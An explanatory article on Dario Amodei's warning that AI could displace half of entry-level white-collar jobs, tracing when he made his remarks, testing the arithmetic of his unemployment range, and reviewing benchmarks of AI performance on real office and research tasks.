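# Dario Amodei's May 2026 warning that AI will eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs

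## What was reported in May 2026, and when Amodei said it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, an American company that develops and sells an AI called Claude. Claude answers questions, summarises and drafts documents, and writes computer code. Much of the work offices give their newest employees is of this kind, and since May 2025 Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI may eliminate entry-level office jobs.

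In May 2026, a new round of news stories carried this warning, along with a prediction that software would soon cost almost nothing. The software remark dated from January, and the remarks on jobs were probably a year old. The dates matter because Amodei gave his forecast a time limit of one to five years, which runs from when he made it.

### Terms used in the debate

An *entry-level white-collar job* is a first or junior post in office work such as finance, law, consulting, administration or software. No official statistic covers these jobs as a group, so to check whether half of them have gone, economists have to use stand-ins, such as the hiring of young workers in particular occupations.

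The *unemployment rate* is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. In a village where 96 people have jobs and 4 are looking for one, the rate is 4 percent. If one of the four stops looking, the rate drops to about 3 percent, although nobody has found work. The rate can therefore miss some of the harm Amodei has in mind, since a graduate who cannot find a first job may go back to university and no longer be counted. The US rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, an article on the company's own labour research.

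*Augmentation* means AI helping a person do a task, and *automation* means AI doing the task in the person's place. An analyst who has Claude check the figures in her report is using AI for augmentation. If her manager has Claude write the report instead, he has automated that task. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because a machine does the work. By this definition, a bank that stops recruiting graduates for that reason has displaced workers even if it dismisses nobody, so layoff counts don't capture all displacement.

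*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do, or how much of it people already use AI for. The two can differ widely because a firm may take years to adopt a tool that already works. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, measures actual use. As Lichtenberg describes it, McCrory looks for jobs in which people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks, then compares unemployment among workers in those jobs with that among less exposed workers. A high score does not mean that a job is about to disappear. McCrory found no occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs, in which Claude handles every task.

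### The stories of 16 to 19 May

On 19 May 2026 the Indian news agency ANI published a story in which Amodei warned of a "serious employment crisis". Several outlets ran it, including Punjab Kesari, under the title *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of “serious employment crisis”*, and Asianet Newsable, which published the text from the agency's feed unedited. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reworked the story as current news. The quotations came from an interview with the American channel Fox News, but ANI did not say when the interview took place.

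In that interview Amodei said that AI had gone in two years from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student. He worried that it would first augment and "before long" replace junior work in finance, consulting and technology, such as summarising documents and preparing financial reports. He said big effects within one to five years would not surprise him. He also said that chief executives told one another much the same in private, but that ordinary people and members of Congress had not heard it. He did not think anyone could halt the technology, because Chinese developers would win if the American companies stopped. His first remedy was measurement, through the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's project for tracking how people use AI and how it affects employment. He also wanted to teach people to use AI, and he thought governments might "eventually" have to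 tax companies like his own.

Amodei hedges nearly all of this, saying that he worries, that there may be a crisis, or that he would not be surprised. Some of the hedging disappeared when the quotations were repeated. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, published on 20 April 2026, quotes him as telling Fox, without a hedge, that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems". That sentence does not appear in ANI's longer quotation, where he says he worries that AI will augment such work and then replace it. The article also attributes to Fox his line that most people are "unaware that this is about to happen", which he had said to the news site Axios.

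The other item circulating that week was a clip from a Wall Street Journal interview in which Amodei says software will become cheap, "maybe essentially free". NewsX treated this as a new stage in his warnings, writing that he had "now" turned his attention from office workers in general to the people who build software.

### Dating the two interviews

NewsX places the Journal interview at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor-in-chief, spoke with Amodei there on 20 January 2026, and people shared the clip again in May. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 January that he had also repeated his jobs forecast at Davos the week before, so he was making both predictions in the same few days.

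The Fox interview is harder to date because no dated recording or transcript of the original broadcast has turned up. Fox News has a page for an Amodei interview about AI and job losses, in which he urges lawmakers to "act now", but the page doesn't give a date or programme name, and its one-sentence summary has too little detail to match with the quotations. The interview was certainly not new in May 2026, since the quotations were in print by late March and the Miami Herald article ran a month before ANI's.

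The better evidence points to the last days of May 2025. *AI unemployment discourse is heating up*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Amodei's interview with Axios, published on 28 May 2025, drew so much attention that it led to a Fox News appearance "soon after", where he suggested taxing AI companies. The stored text of the issue is undated, but its news items include a draft plan to rename the US AI Safety Institute and the release of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model named for the date 28 May. These items put the issue at about 30 May 2025 and the Fox appearance within a day or two of the Axios story.

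The wording of the Fox quotes also fits spring 2025. Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei for CNN (2025) on 29 May 2025, and CNN's written story (2025) quotes him as saying "I don't think we can stop this bus". The Fox version is "I don't think we can stop the AI bus". KRDO, a Colorado station that carried CNN's takeaways from the interview, quotes him describing AI as "as good as a smart college student", the same comparison he made on Fox. He also said that measuring the effects was one of the "first steps" Anthropic was taking. That phrase suits spring 2025 much better than spring 2026, because by July 2026 McCrory was summing up 18 months of the company's economic research.

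The simpler explanation is that ANI's quotations come from the appearance Transformer described, though this evidence doesn't prove it. Amodei often repeats himself and could have given Fox a second interview later with many of the same lines, but he would have had to mention the bus, the college student and the tax proposal again in that one interview.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* gives a different origin, attributing very similar remarks to an interview with Anderson Cooper broadcast on 16 November 2025. Amodei appeared that day on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, for which Cooper also works. Cooper interviewed him twice that year for two different broadcasters, so a mix-up would be easy. The IBTimes UK article includes points missing from ANI's story, such as that designing AI to assist workers would not be enough in the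 long run, but these could have come from the full Fox interview as easily as from *60 Minutes*. Transformer tied the tax proposal to Fox at the time, which is evidence against the November date.

If the Fox interview does date from late May 2025, Amodei's window of one to five years runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030, and it had just begun when the ANI story appeared. Someone who took the story for fresh news would have placed the window a year later, from mid-2027 to mid-2031, and might have concluded that there was nothing to check yet. The two years of progress in his comparison with students would likewise have ended in 2025, leaving out everything that AI developers have released since.

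Amodei himself has made the time frame somewhat unclear. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he again said one to five years, both at Davos and in an essay published that month. He may have been restating his earlier forecast, which runs to 2030, or making a new one that runs to 2031. The difference will matter if the jobs still exist in 2030.

### What he did say that month

Amodei's best-documented public remarks on jobs in May 2026 were milder than anything in the ANI story. On 5 May, at an Anthropic press briefing in Lower Manhattan on financial services, he shared the stage for the first time with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. A year earlier, Amodei had described junior staff in finance as among those most at risk.

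Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported from the event that Amodei now talked about people doing more of whatever part of a job AI leaves to them, and becoming far more productive at it. Amodei quickly added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain might suffer a "big disruption". He and Dimon both favoured some kind of wage support for displaced workers, and government money for retraining. Lichtenberg saw a change of narrative, but it looks more like a change of emphasis, since Amodei still said serious disruption was possible and Lichtenberg doesn't report him withdrawing the earlier numbers.

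The warning in the 19 May headlines was older than Amodei's reassurance to bankers on 5 May, so he had not moved from reassurance to alarm between those dates. He did harden his tone again in June. On 10 June he published an essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", and gave ABC News an interview about it, which Leath (2026) wrote up in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He argued that month that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Huamani (2026) covered the proposals for the Associated Press in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*.

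### His main statements in order

- **28 May 2025, Axios.** AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) has the interview).
- **29 May 2025, CNN.** He repeats the forecast to Anderson Cooper and says he is raising the alarm because other AI leaders have done less to do so.
- **About 30 May 2025, Fox News (probable date).** He warns of a "serious employment crisis", in the words that ANI circulated a year later.
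- **16 November 2025, *60 Minutes*.** He expects the effect on jobs to come faster than with earlier technologies, as Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* reported.
- **20 January 2026, Davos.** He tells the Wall Street Journal that software may become "essentially free"; that week he also repeats the jobs forecast.
- **January 2026, "The Adolescence of Technology".** This long essay on the dangers of AI, which Fortune (2026) discussed on 27 January, describes the technology as a general substitute for human labour.
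- **5 May 2026, New York.** On stage with Dimon he stresses higher productivity, with a warning about speed.
- **10 June 2026, "Policy on the AI Exponential".** He calls for taxes on AI companies to fund a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, if job losses prove widespread and permanent (Bloomberg Law summarises the essay).

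## The forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast, which Axios reported in May 2025, is that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

Most of that wording is the reporters' own. "Wipe out" is their paraphrase, and the only unemployment figure they quoted from him comes from a scenario in which "20% of people don't have jobs". In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei confirms he predicted that AI could "displace" half of these jobs in one to five years, but the essay's discussion of jobs leaves out the unemployment range.

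The Fox version, which Asianet Newsable carried, is much weaker and includes neither number. Amodei feared that the supply of entry-level office work would "contract and dry up", and he thought "big effects" might come within the same one to five years.

None of these versions includes a probability, and a forecast that something "could" happen isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. It is more useful to ask what the world would look like in 2030 if Amodei turned out to be right, and the answer depends a good deal on which verb the forecast uses.

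### Eliminate, displace, replace or disrupt

Headline writers used "eliminate" from the start, as in Morris's (2025) *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*. Amodei's verbs are softer and less consistent. In the essay, he uses "displace" for half of these jobs, describes the same half as "disrupted" a few paragraphs later, and writes in a footnote that AI will "disrupt" them.

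| Wording | Where it appears | What would have to be true | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate or wipe out half | Axios, Morris | Employers have half as many junior office posts as in May 2025 | Mid-2030 |
| Displace half | Amodei's essay | AI has taken half of the posts, or of the openings for them, even if nobody was dismissed | Mid-2030, or January 2031 if the essay restarted the clock |
| Replace, with "big effects" | Fox interview | AI does enough junior work in people's place for the effect to show; no share given | Some time from mid-2026 to mid-2030 |
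| Disrupt half | Amodei's essay | Half of the jobs have changed a great deal, though people may still hold them | Mid-2030 or January 2031 |
| Unemployment of 10–20 percent | Axios | The official rate reaches at least 10 percent | Mid-2030 |

These claims are very different. If a junior accountant who used to reconcile accounts now checks the AI's reconciliations, her job has been disrupted but not eliminated. If that happened to half of all junior staff, the unemployment rate might not change at all. The Fox version is weak enough that a lasting slump in the hiring of young programmers might make it true.

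"Displace" seems the fairest word to hold him to. He chose it when restating his own prediction, and he probably doesn't mean anything milder by "disrupted", since he uses that word while defending the same prediction. He also complains in the essay that some people missed the time range and thought he was describing the present. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

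Other retellings have broadened the claim. Technology Magazine (2026) omitted "entry-level" and reported him as predicting that AI could replace up to half of "the white-collar workforce", which would be about 51 million people in the United States. Fortune (2026), by contrast, wrote in June that he had retreated from the forecast. His tone had softened in May but hardened again in June, which is hard to reconcile with a retraction.

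### Why junior office work would go first

Amodei's argument starts with the tasks junior office workers do. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview* reports that he listed summarising a document, turning a set of sources into a report, and writing computer code as skills these jobs need, and that he thought AI already had all of them.

His example from law shows why earlier software did not automate this work. First-year associates at law firms spend much of their time reviewing documents, and Technology Magazine quotes him as saying that this is very repetitive "but every example is different". A conventional program needs a rule for each case, and nobody can write rules for every contract a firm might handle, so firms gave the job to graduates. A system like Claude can read an unfamiliar contract without a rule written for it.

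He then expects AI to go from helping workers to replacing them. In May 2025 he said that 60 percent of AI use augmented people's work and 40 percent automated it, and that the automated share was growing. He told Axios that the shift towards automation could take "as little as a couple of years or less". He also thinks a large fraction of employers would like to use AI to cut costs and employ fewer people.

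This is the weakest step because the 60–40 split describes how people use AI and is weak evidence of how many jobs are at risk. An office could automate 40 percent of the tasks it gives to Claude and keep all its staff, either because those tasks were a small part of the work or because people filled the time with something else. People also disagree about whether the rest of a job expands to fill the time, and Amodei has argued both sides.

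Axios, drawing on Amodei and others, described a sequence in which companies first stop creating new posts, then stop backfilling (hiring a replacement when someone leaves), and only then replace the people they still employ. Junior posts are especially vulnerable to a hiring freeze because people don't stay in them long. A bank with 100 analysts who each stay two years hires 50 a year. If it stops hiring, it has 50 analysts after one year and none after two, without dismissing anyone. The speed of the forecast is less far-fetched than it sounds, because employers could halve the number of junior posts in a few years just by not advertising them. The people harmed would be graduates who couldn't get hired.

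### Why he expects this wave to differ from earlier ones

Amodei accepts that machines have taken over work many times before and that people found other work, but he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. He writes in the essay that about 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. The share is now in the low single digits, he writes, because machines took over the farming and people moved to factories and later to offices.

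One of his reasons is the speed of AI progress. Within two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He concedes that speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't stop a labour market from eventually recovering. This concession barely weakens a forecast that ends in 2030, since a bad transition would be enough to make it come true.

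The breadth of AI's abilities matters more to the argument. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, even though the knowledge differs. If a machine took over junior work in finance alone, graduates could go into consulting or law, and students could change their degrees. If AI takes over all three at once, they lose those alternatives. Ploughmen replaced by tractors could take factory jobs, which tractors couldn't do. Amodei says that AI will also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates to replace the old ones, which is what he means by calling it a "general labor substitute for humans".

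He adds that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, having gone from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. It may therefore harm people of lower intellectual ability in every occupation, and retraining would not help them much. He fears an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass. This argument doesn't quite support the forecast about junior jobs, though, because junior staff lack experience, not necessarily ability. A first-year associate at a leading law firm may be one of the most able people there. If AI harms less able people first, it should threaten a weak senior employee before a gifted junior one.

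His remaining reason is that AI developers look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them. When a machine does 99 percent of a job, people usually keep the last 1 percent and do far more of it, but that work shrinks if developers train models to do it too. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this limit was permanent, but developers fixed it. Developers have less to train on when mistakes are harder to spot than a miscounted finger. A bad judgement about which clause in a contract matters, for example, may not come to light for years.

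Amodei also answers several objections:

- **People will move to physical work.** He replies that machines already do much of it, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots.
- **Some jobs need a human touch.** He is less sure here, but he points out that companies already use AI for customer service and that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist.
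- **Comparative advantage will protect people.** This is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the bother of dealing with the person may cost more than the work is worth. Even if it doesn't, the pay could be very low.

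The reply about low pay doesn't support the unemployment forecast, because someone who loses an office job and takes a badly paid one elsewhere counts as employed. If AI drives down wages, the result could be as grim as Amodei fears while the unemployment rate stays near 5 percent.

Amodei concedes most to the objection that companies adopt new technology slowly. When he wrote the essay, he thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. He allowed up to five years for the jobs to disappear because some firms will take years to use it, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, interprets the 50 percent figure the same way. The time limit is therefore largely a guess about how quickly employers will change, and rapid progress in AI since then doesn't show whether that guess is right.

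His record suggests that he overestimates how quickly businesses adopt AI. Kahn recalls that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 this was largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said he expects AI to become extremely good but to enter the economy "more slowly".

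### Do the two numbers fit together?

Simple arithmetic can show whether losing the share of jobs Amodei warned about would produce the unemployment rate he gave. Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) put US unemployment at 4 percent in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* put the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, at about 170.5 million, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed.

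At 10 percent unemployment, 17.1 million people would be out of work, 10.2 million more than now. At 20 percent, the total would be 34.1 million, 27.2 million more than now. If the increase came entirely from people losing entry-level white-collar jobs, and all of them kept looking for work without finding any, then the increase would equal the number of those jobs lost. For that to be half of all such jobs, there must have been about 20 million of them originally at the 10 percent rate, and about 54 million at the 20 percent rate.

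Workers' ages can serve as a rough substitute for the missing count of entry-level jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of each age group working in each broad type of occupation. Counting management, professional, sales and office occupations as white-collar gives about 102 million workers in 2025. The table shows, for different groups of these workers, what the unemployment rate would be if half the group lost their jobs and none of them found other work.

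| Who counts as entry-level | Jobs (millions) | Half of them (millions) | Resulting unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers under 25, without sales | 6.4 | 3.2 | 5.9% |
| White-collar workers under 25 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.7% |
| White-collar workers under 35, without sales | 26.5 | 13.2 | 11.8% |
| White-collar workers under 35 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 13.4% |
| All white-collar workers | 102 | 51 | 34% |

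The bottom of Amodei's range is possible only if "entry-level" is defined broadly. There are far too few workers under 25 to reach 10 percent. About two-thirds of all white-collar workers under 35 would have to count as entry-level, and that group includes shop assistants, nurses, schoolteachers and many managers in their early thirties. The top of the range is not plausible, because it would require 54 million entry-level jobs, more than half of all white-collar jobs.

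The table also assumes that no one who loses a job finds other work or stops looking, which pushes the unemployment rate up. If half of the 16 million people in the under-35 row found other work, the rate would be 8.7 percent instead of 13.4. If instead a third of them stopped looking, they would no longer count as unemployed, and the rate would be a little under 11 percent.

For unemployment to reach 20 percent, then, many people outside entry-level office work would also have to lose their jobs. AI might replace experienced staff, which Amodei expects to happen eventually. Or people who had lost their jobs might spend less, leading restaurants and shops to lay off workers whose jobs AI had not threatened. Either could happen, but the 20 percent figure would then be a separate and bolder prediction, because losing half of the junior jobs would explain only part of it.

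Anthropic's own economists have since modeled the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper's "cognitive" occupations are the same four groups as in the table above. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), white-collar employment falls by about 4 percent and unemployment rises to 4.6 percent in the middle scenario. In the extreme scenario, white-collar employment falls by more than 20 percent and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent.

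Only the extreme scenario falls within Amodei's range, near the bottom. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some outside economists who reviewed the model thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

The extreme scenario is compatible with the forecast about junior jobs. A 20 percent fall in white-collar employment is about 20 million jobs, and if all the losses fell on workers under 35, well over half of their white-collar jobs would be gone. The model doesn't separate junior staff from senior, so it doesn't predict how much of the loss would fall on young workers. It also leaves out the way layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs, so it may understate how high unemployment could go.

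### Who would train the senior staff?

The lawyer Emily Galvin-Almanza has objected that firms which stop hiring juniors will later lack experienced staff. Lawyers learn to judge contracts by reading hundreds of routine ones, and if AI does that reading, it is not obvious how the next generation will learn.

According to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), AI is already removing some of the work that young lawyers train on, and large firms' business model depends on many juniors learning on the job. Fortune reports that the profession wants more senior lawyers, but its entry-level hiring no longer rises with its growth. If both trends continue, firms will be competing for senior lawyers without training enough of them.

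This reason may not be enough to keep any one firm hiring juniors. Training costs money now and pays off years later, when the trained person may work for someone else. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 on training a junior and gains $150,000 from her later work if she stays. The training is worth it for the profession as a whole. But if there is an even chance that a rival hires her away, the firm can expect to get back only $75,000. It therefore does better to train nobody and try to poach trained workers from other firms, which all have the same incentive.

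Firms faced this problem long before AI, and they trained people anyway, partly because juniors brought in income while they learned. Clients paid for the hours that associates spent on document review. AI threatens that arrangement by doing the review for very little, which leaves the firm with the cost of training but much less of the income that covered it. Juniors could accept lower pay in return for training, but many have student loans to repay.

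A proposal published by Brookings treats the pipeline as a shared problem of this kind. Its model is medicine, where American taxpayers help pay to train hospital doctors because everybody benefits from competent ones. In office work, firms that automate their entry-level roles would pay into a common fund for training posts across industries. The fund would be unnecessary if the risk of running out of senior staff were enough to restrain each firm on its own.

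Some firms may still have reasons to keep juniors. A law firm's contribution to Bloomberg Government, *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*, says that senior lawyers can sometimes do the junior work on small matters, but that AI makes juniors more productive on large and complex ones. It also predicts that clients who save money on routine work will make more deals and get into more disputes. A law firm has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it implies that keeping juniors benefits the firm this year rather than in ten years. Firms also have more to gain from training when their skills are hard to use elsewhere or their staff rarely leave.

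Timing weakens the objection further. A firm that stopped hiring graduates in 2026 might not run short of senior lawyers until the 2030s, after the period Amodei's forecast covers. Its partners may also be counting on AI being able to do the senior work by then. If they are wrong, the firm will face the shortage Galvin-Almanza describes, but the entry-level jobs will already have gone.

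## The claim that AI went from high-school to college level in two years

Amodei's forecast for junior office jobs rests partly on how capable AI is and how fast it improves. On Fox News, he said AI had been "at the level of a smart high school student" two years earlier and was now probably "at the level of a smart college student and reaching beyond that", according to Asianet Newsable.

He has made nearly the same comparison at least twice since. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, released on 30 July 2025, he put the high-school stage "a couple years ago" and said models were now getting to "smart college student, Ph.D." (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In January 2026 he told NBC News that between 2023 and 2026 models had gone from a smart high-school student to PhD level in coding, biology and the life sciences, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on AI's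 Adolescence* (2026).

If the Fox interview dates from May 2025, "two years ago" meant spring 2023, and in July it meant mid-2023. Someone who read the quotation as news in May 2026 would have thought AI had only just reached college level, although Amodei had put it at PhD level in some subjects four months earlier.

### Why he expects steady improvement

Amodei bases his expectations on *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of AI models as developers train them with more computing power. The original laws describe a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. This error is roughly proportional to C^(−b), where C is the computing power used in training and b is a small number. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining error by about 11 percent. Progress stays steady only if spending on computing keeps multiplying, as it has for years.

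In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the laws more broadly, as predicting exponential growth in "general cognitive capabilities", and says over a decade of evidence supports them. That goes beyond the formula. A model that predicts text better usually does better at other tasks too, but the formula can't be used to predict when it will write a sound legal memo. The comparison to high-school and college levels is Amodei's own impression of the results.

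Amodei told Kantrowitz there was a 20 or 25 percent chance that models would stop improving within two years, in which case his warnings would look "totally silly".

Amodei was right that models would keep getting better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

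### What a school level leaves out

A school level is useful shorthand for what a person can do because human abilities tend to be correlated. A student who can pass a college physics exam can probably also remember what her manager asked for last week and notice that a form is missing a page. Employers take these other abilities for granted and don't test for them. They can't do that with an AI model, which may pass the exam and still fail to notice the missing page.

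The best AI models now perform far above college level on exams. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from its index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer.

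Exam questions are short and come with everything needed to answer them. Office work often involves many steps, and errors build up. An agent (an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task without error 82 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only 37 percent. In 2025 METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one step.

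Students also learn, which is much of why employers hire them. Kantrowitz raised with Amodei the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection that a model doesn't gain abilities after its training ends, however long it is used in a job. Amodei replied that models do learn within a conversation, and that developers could make conversations vastly longer. He added that ten million Nobel laureates who could never read another textbook would still make many breakthroughs in biology. That answer is reasonable for biology but weaker for a junior accountant, whose value in her second year comes largely from knowing the clients and how the firm works.

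An employee is also responsible for her work. She can explain a mistake to a client, and her firm can discipline her for it. If an agent makes the mistake, someone else has to answer for it, and that person will want to check the work first.

### Measures closer to office work

The best-known attempt to measure longer tasks is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, not the model. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early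 2025, had one of 50 minutes.

The horizon doubled about every seven months, which makes it about eleven times longer over two years. This is a more precise version of Amodei's comparison, though it mostly concerns software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of the resulting chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

By early 2026 the test could barely measure the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally, because the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test also had few long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the times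 for the rest.

METR released a new version on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models still did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

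Amodei had anticipated this gap. In July 2025 he said that training had brought more progress in mathematics and code than in "more subjective tasks", and he called this a temporary obstacle. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, but no computer can reliably mark a choice of research topic. The obstacle remained sixteen months later. That doesn't prove him wrong, but the delay matters because his forecast has a deadline.

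Two tests from autumn 2025 cover a wider range of occupations. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write assignments based on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. When the test launched, the best model equalled or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in about 71 percent.

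The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations and architectural drawings, and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Both this score and the GDPval score are old for the field, and the contrast between them is more informative than either one. GDPval gives the model one well-described assignment with the files it needs, while a freelance project can take days and require many kinds of work, all of which have to be good enough.

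More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A research group may well expect more than a bank expects of a new graduate, so the models might still be able to do junior work elsewhere.

Agents are inconsistent even on simpler tasks. ShellBench tests them on personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, yet it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3 percent of the time, an error rate too high for an accounts clerk,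 even one with a degree.

### OpenAI's research tasks and jagged ability

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI used data from its own research staff to estimate how much real work agents complete without human help. It estimated that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

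The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. The table shows how often agents succeeded at five of these kinds. The figures for answering technical questions and building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the report.

| Task | What it involves | Completed unaided |
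|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Watching a model's training and spotting faults | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Helping colleagues with tools and code | 72% |
| Launching training runs | Setting up and starting the training of a model | 35% |
| Building environments | Making the simulated tasks on which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | Writing the software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

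People call this unevenness *jagged* ability, meaning that AI does very well at one task and badly at another that the same person could do. An engineer who can write serving code can almost certainly watch a training run, so an employer who saw her do the first would trust her with the second. With an AI agent, nobody can infer either ability from the other. The pattern also differs between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

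Whether a computer can mark the work or it needs judgement doesn't fully explain the table. Agents did worst at serving code, even though a computer can test whether it runs and how fast. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, which may make it harder to write, or OpenAI's researchers may give agents harder assignments there.

The trend also depends on which tasks are counted and how their success is judged. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks people hand over. This could bias the trend in either direction, because people learn what agents are good at but also give better agents harder work. In its first report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier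 to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how long a task OpenAI's researchers can safely delegate. Success falls from 46 to 35 percent as tasks double in length. If shorter tasks follow the same curve, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. After allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, Naam similarly estimates an 80 percent success rate on tasks of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. On METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview had already achieved the same success rate on four-hour tasks in early 2026.

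Some of that gap exists because the two measures count time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well might be up to ten times faster. Naam finds the gap larger than that and attributes it to the messiness of real work.

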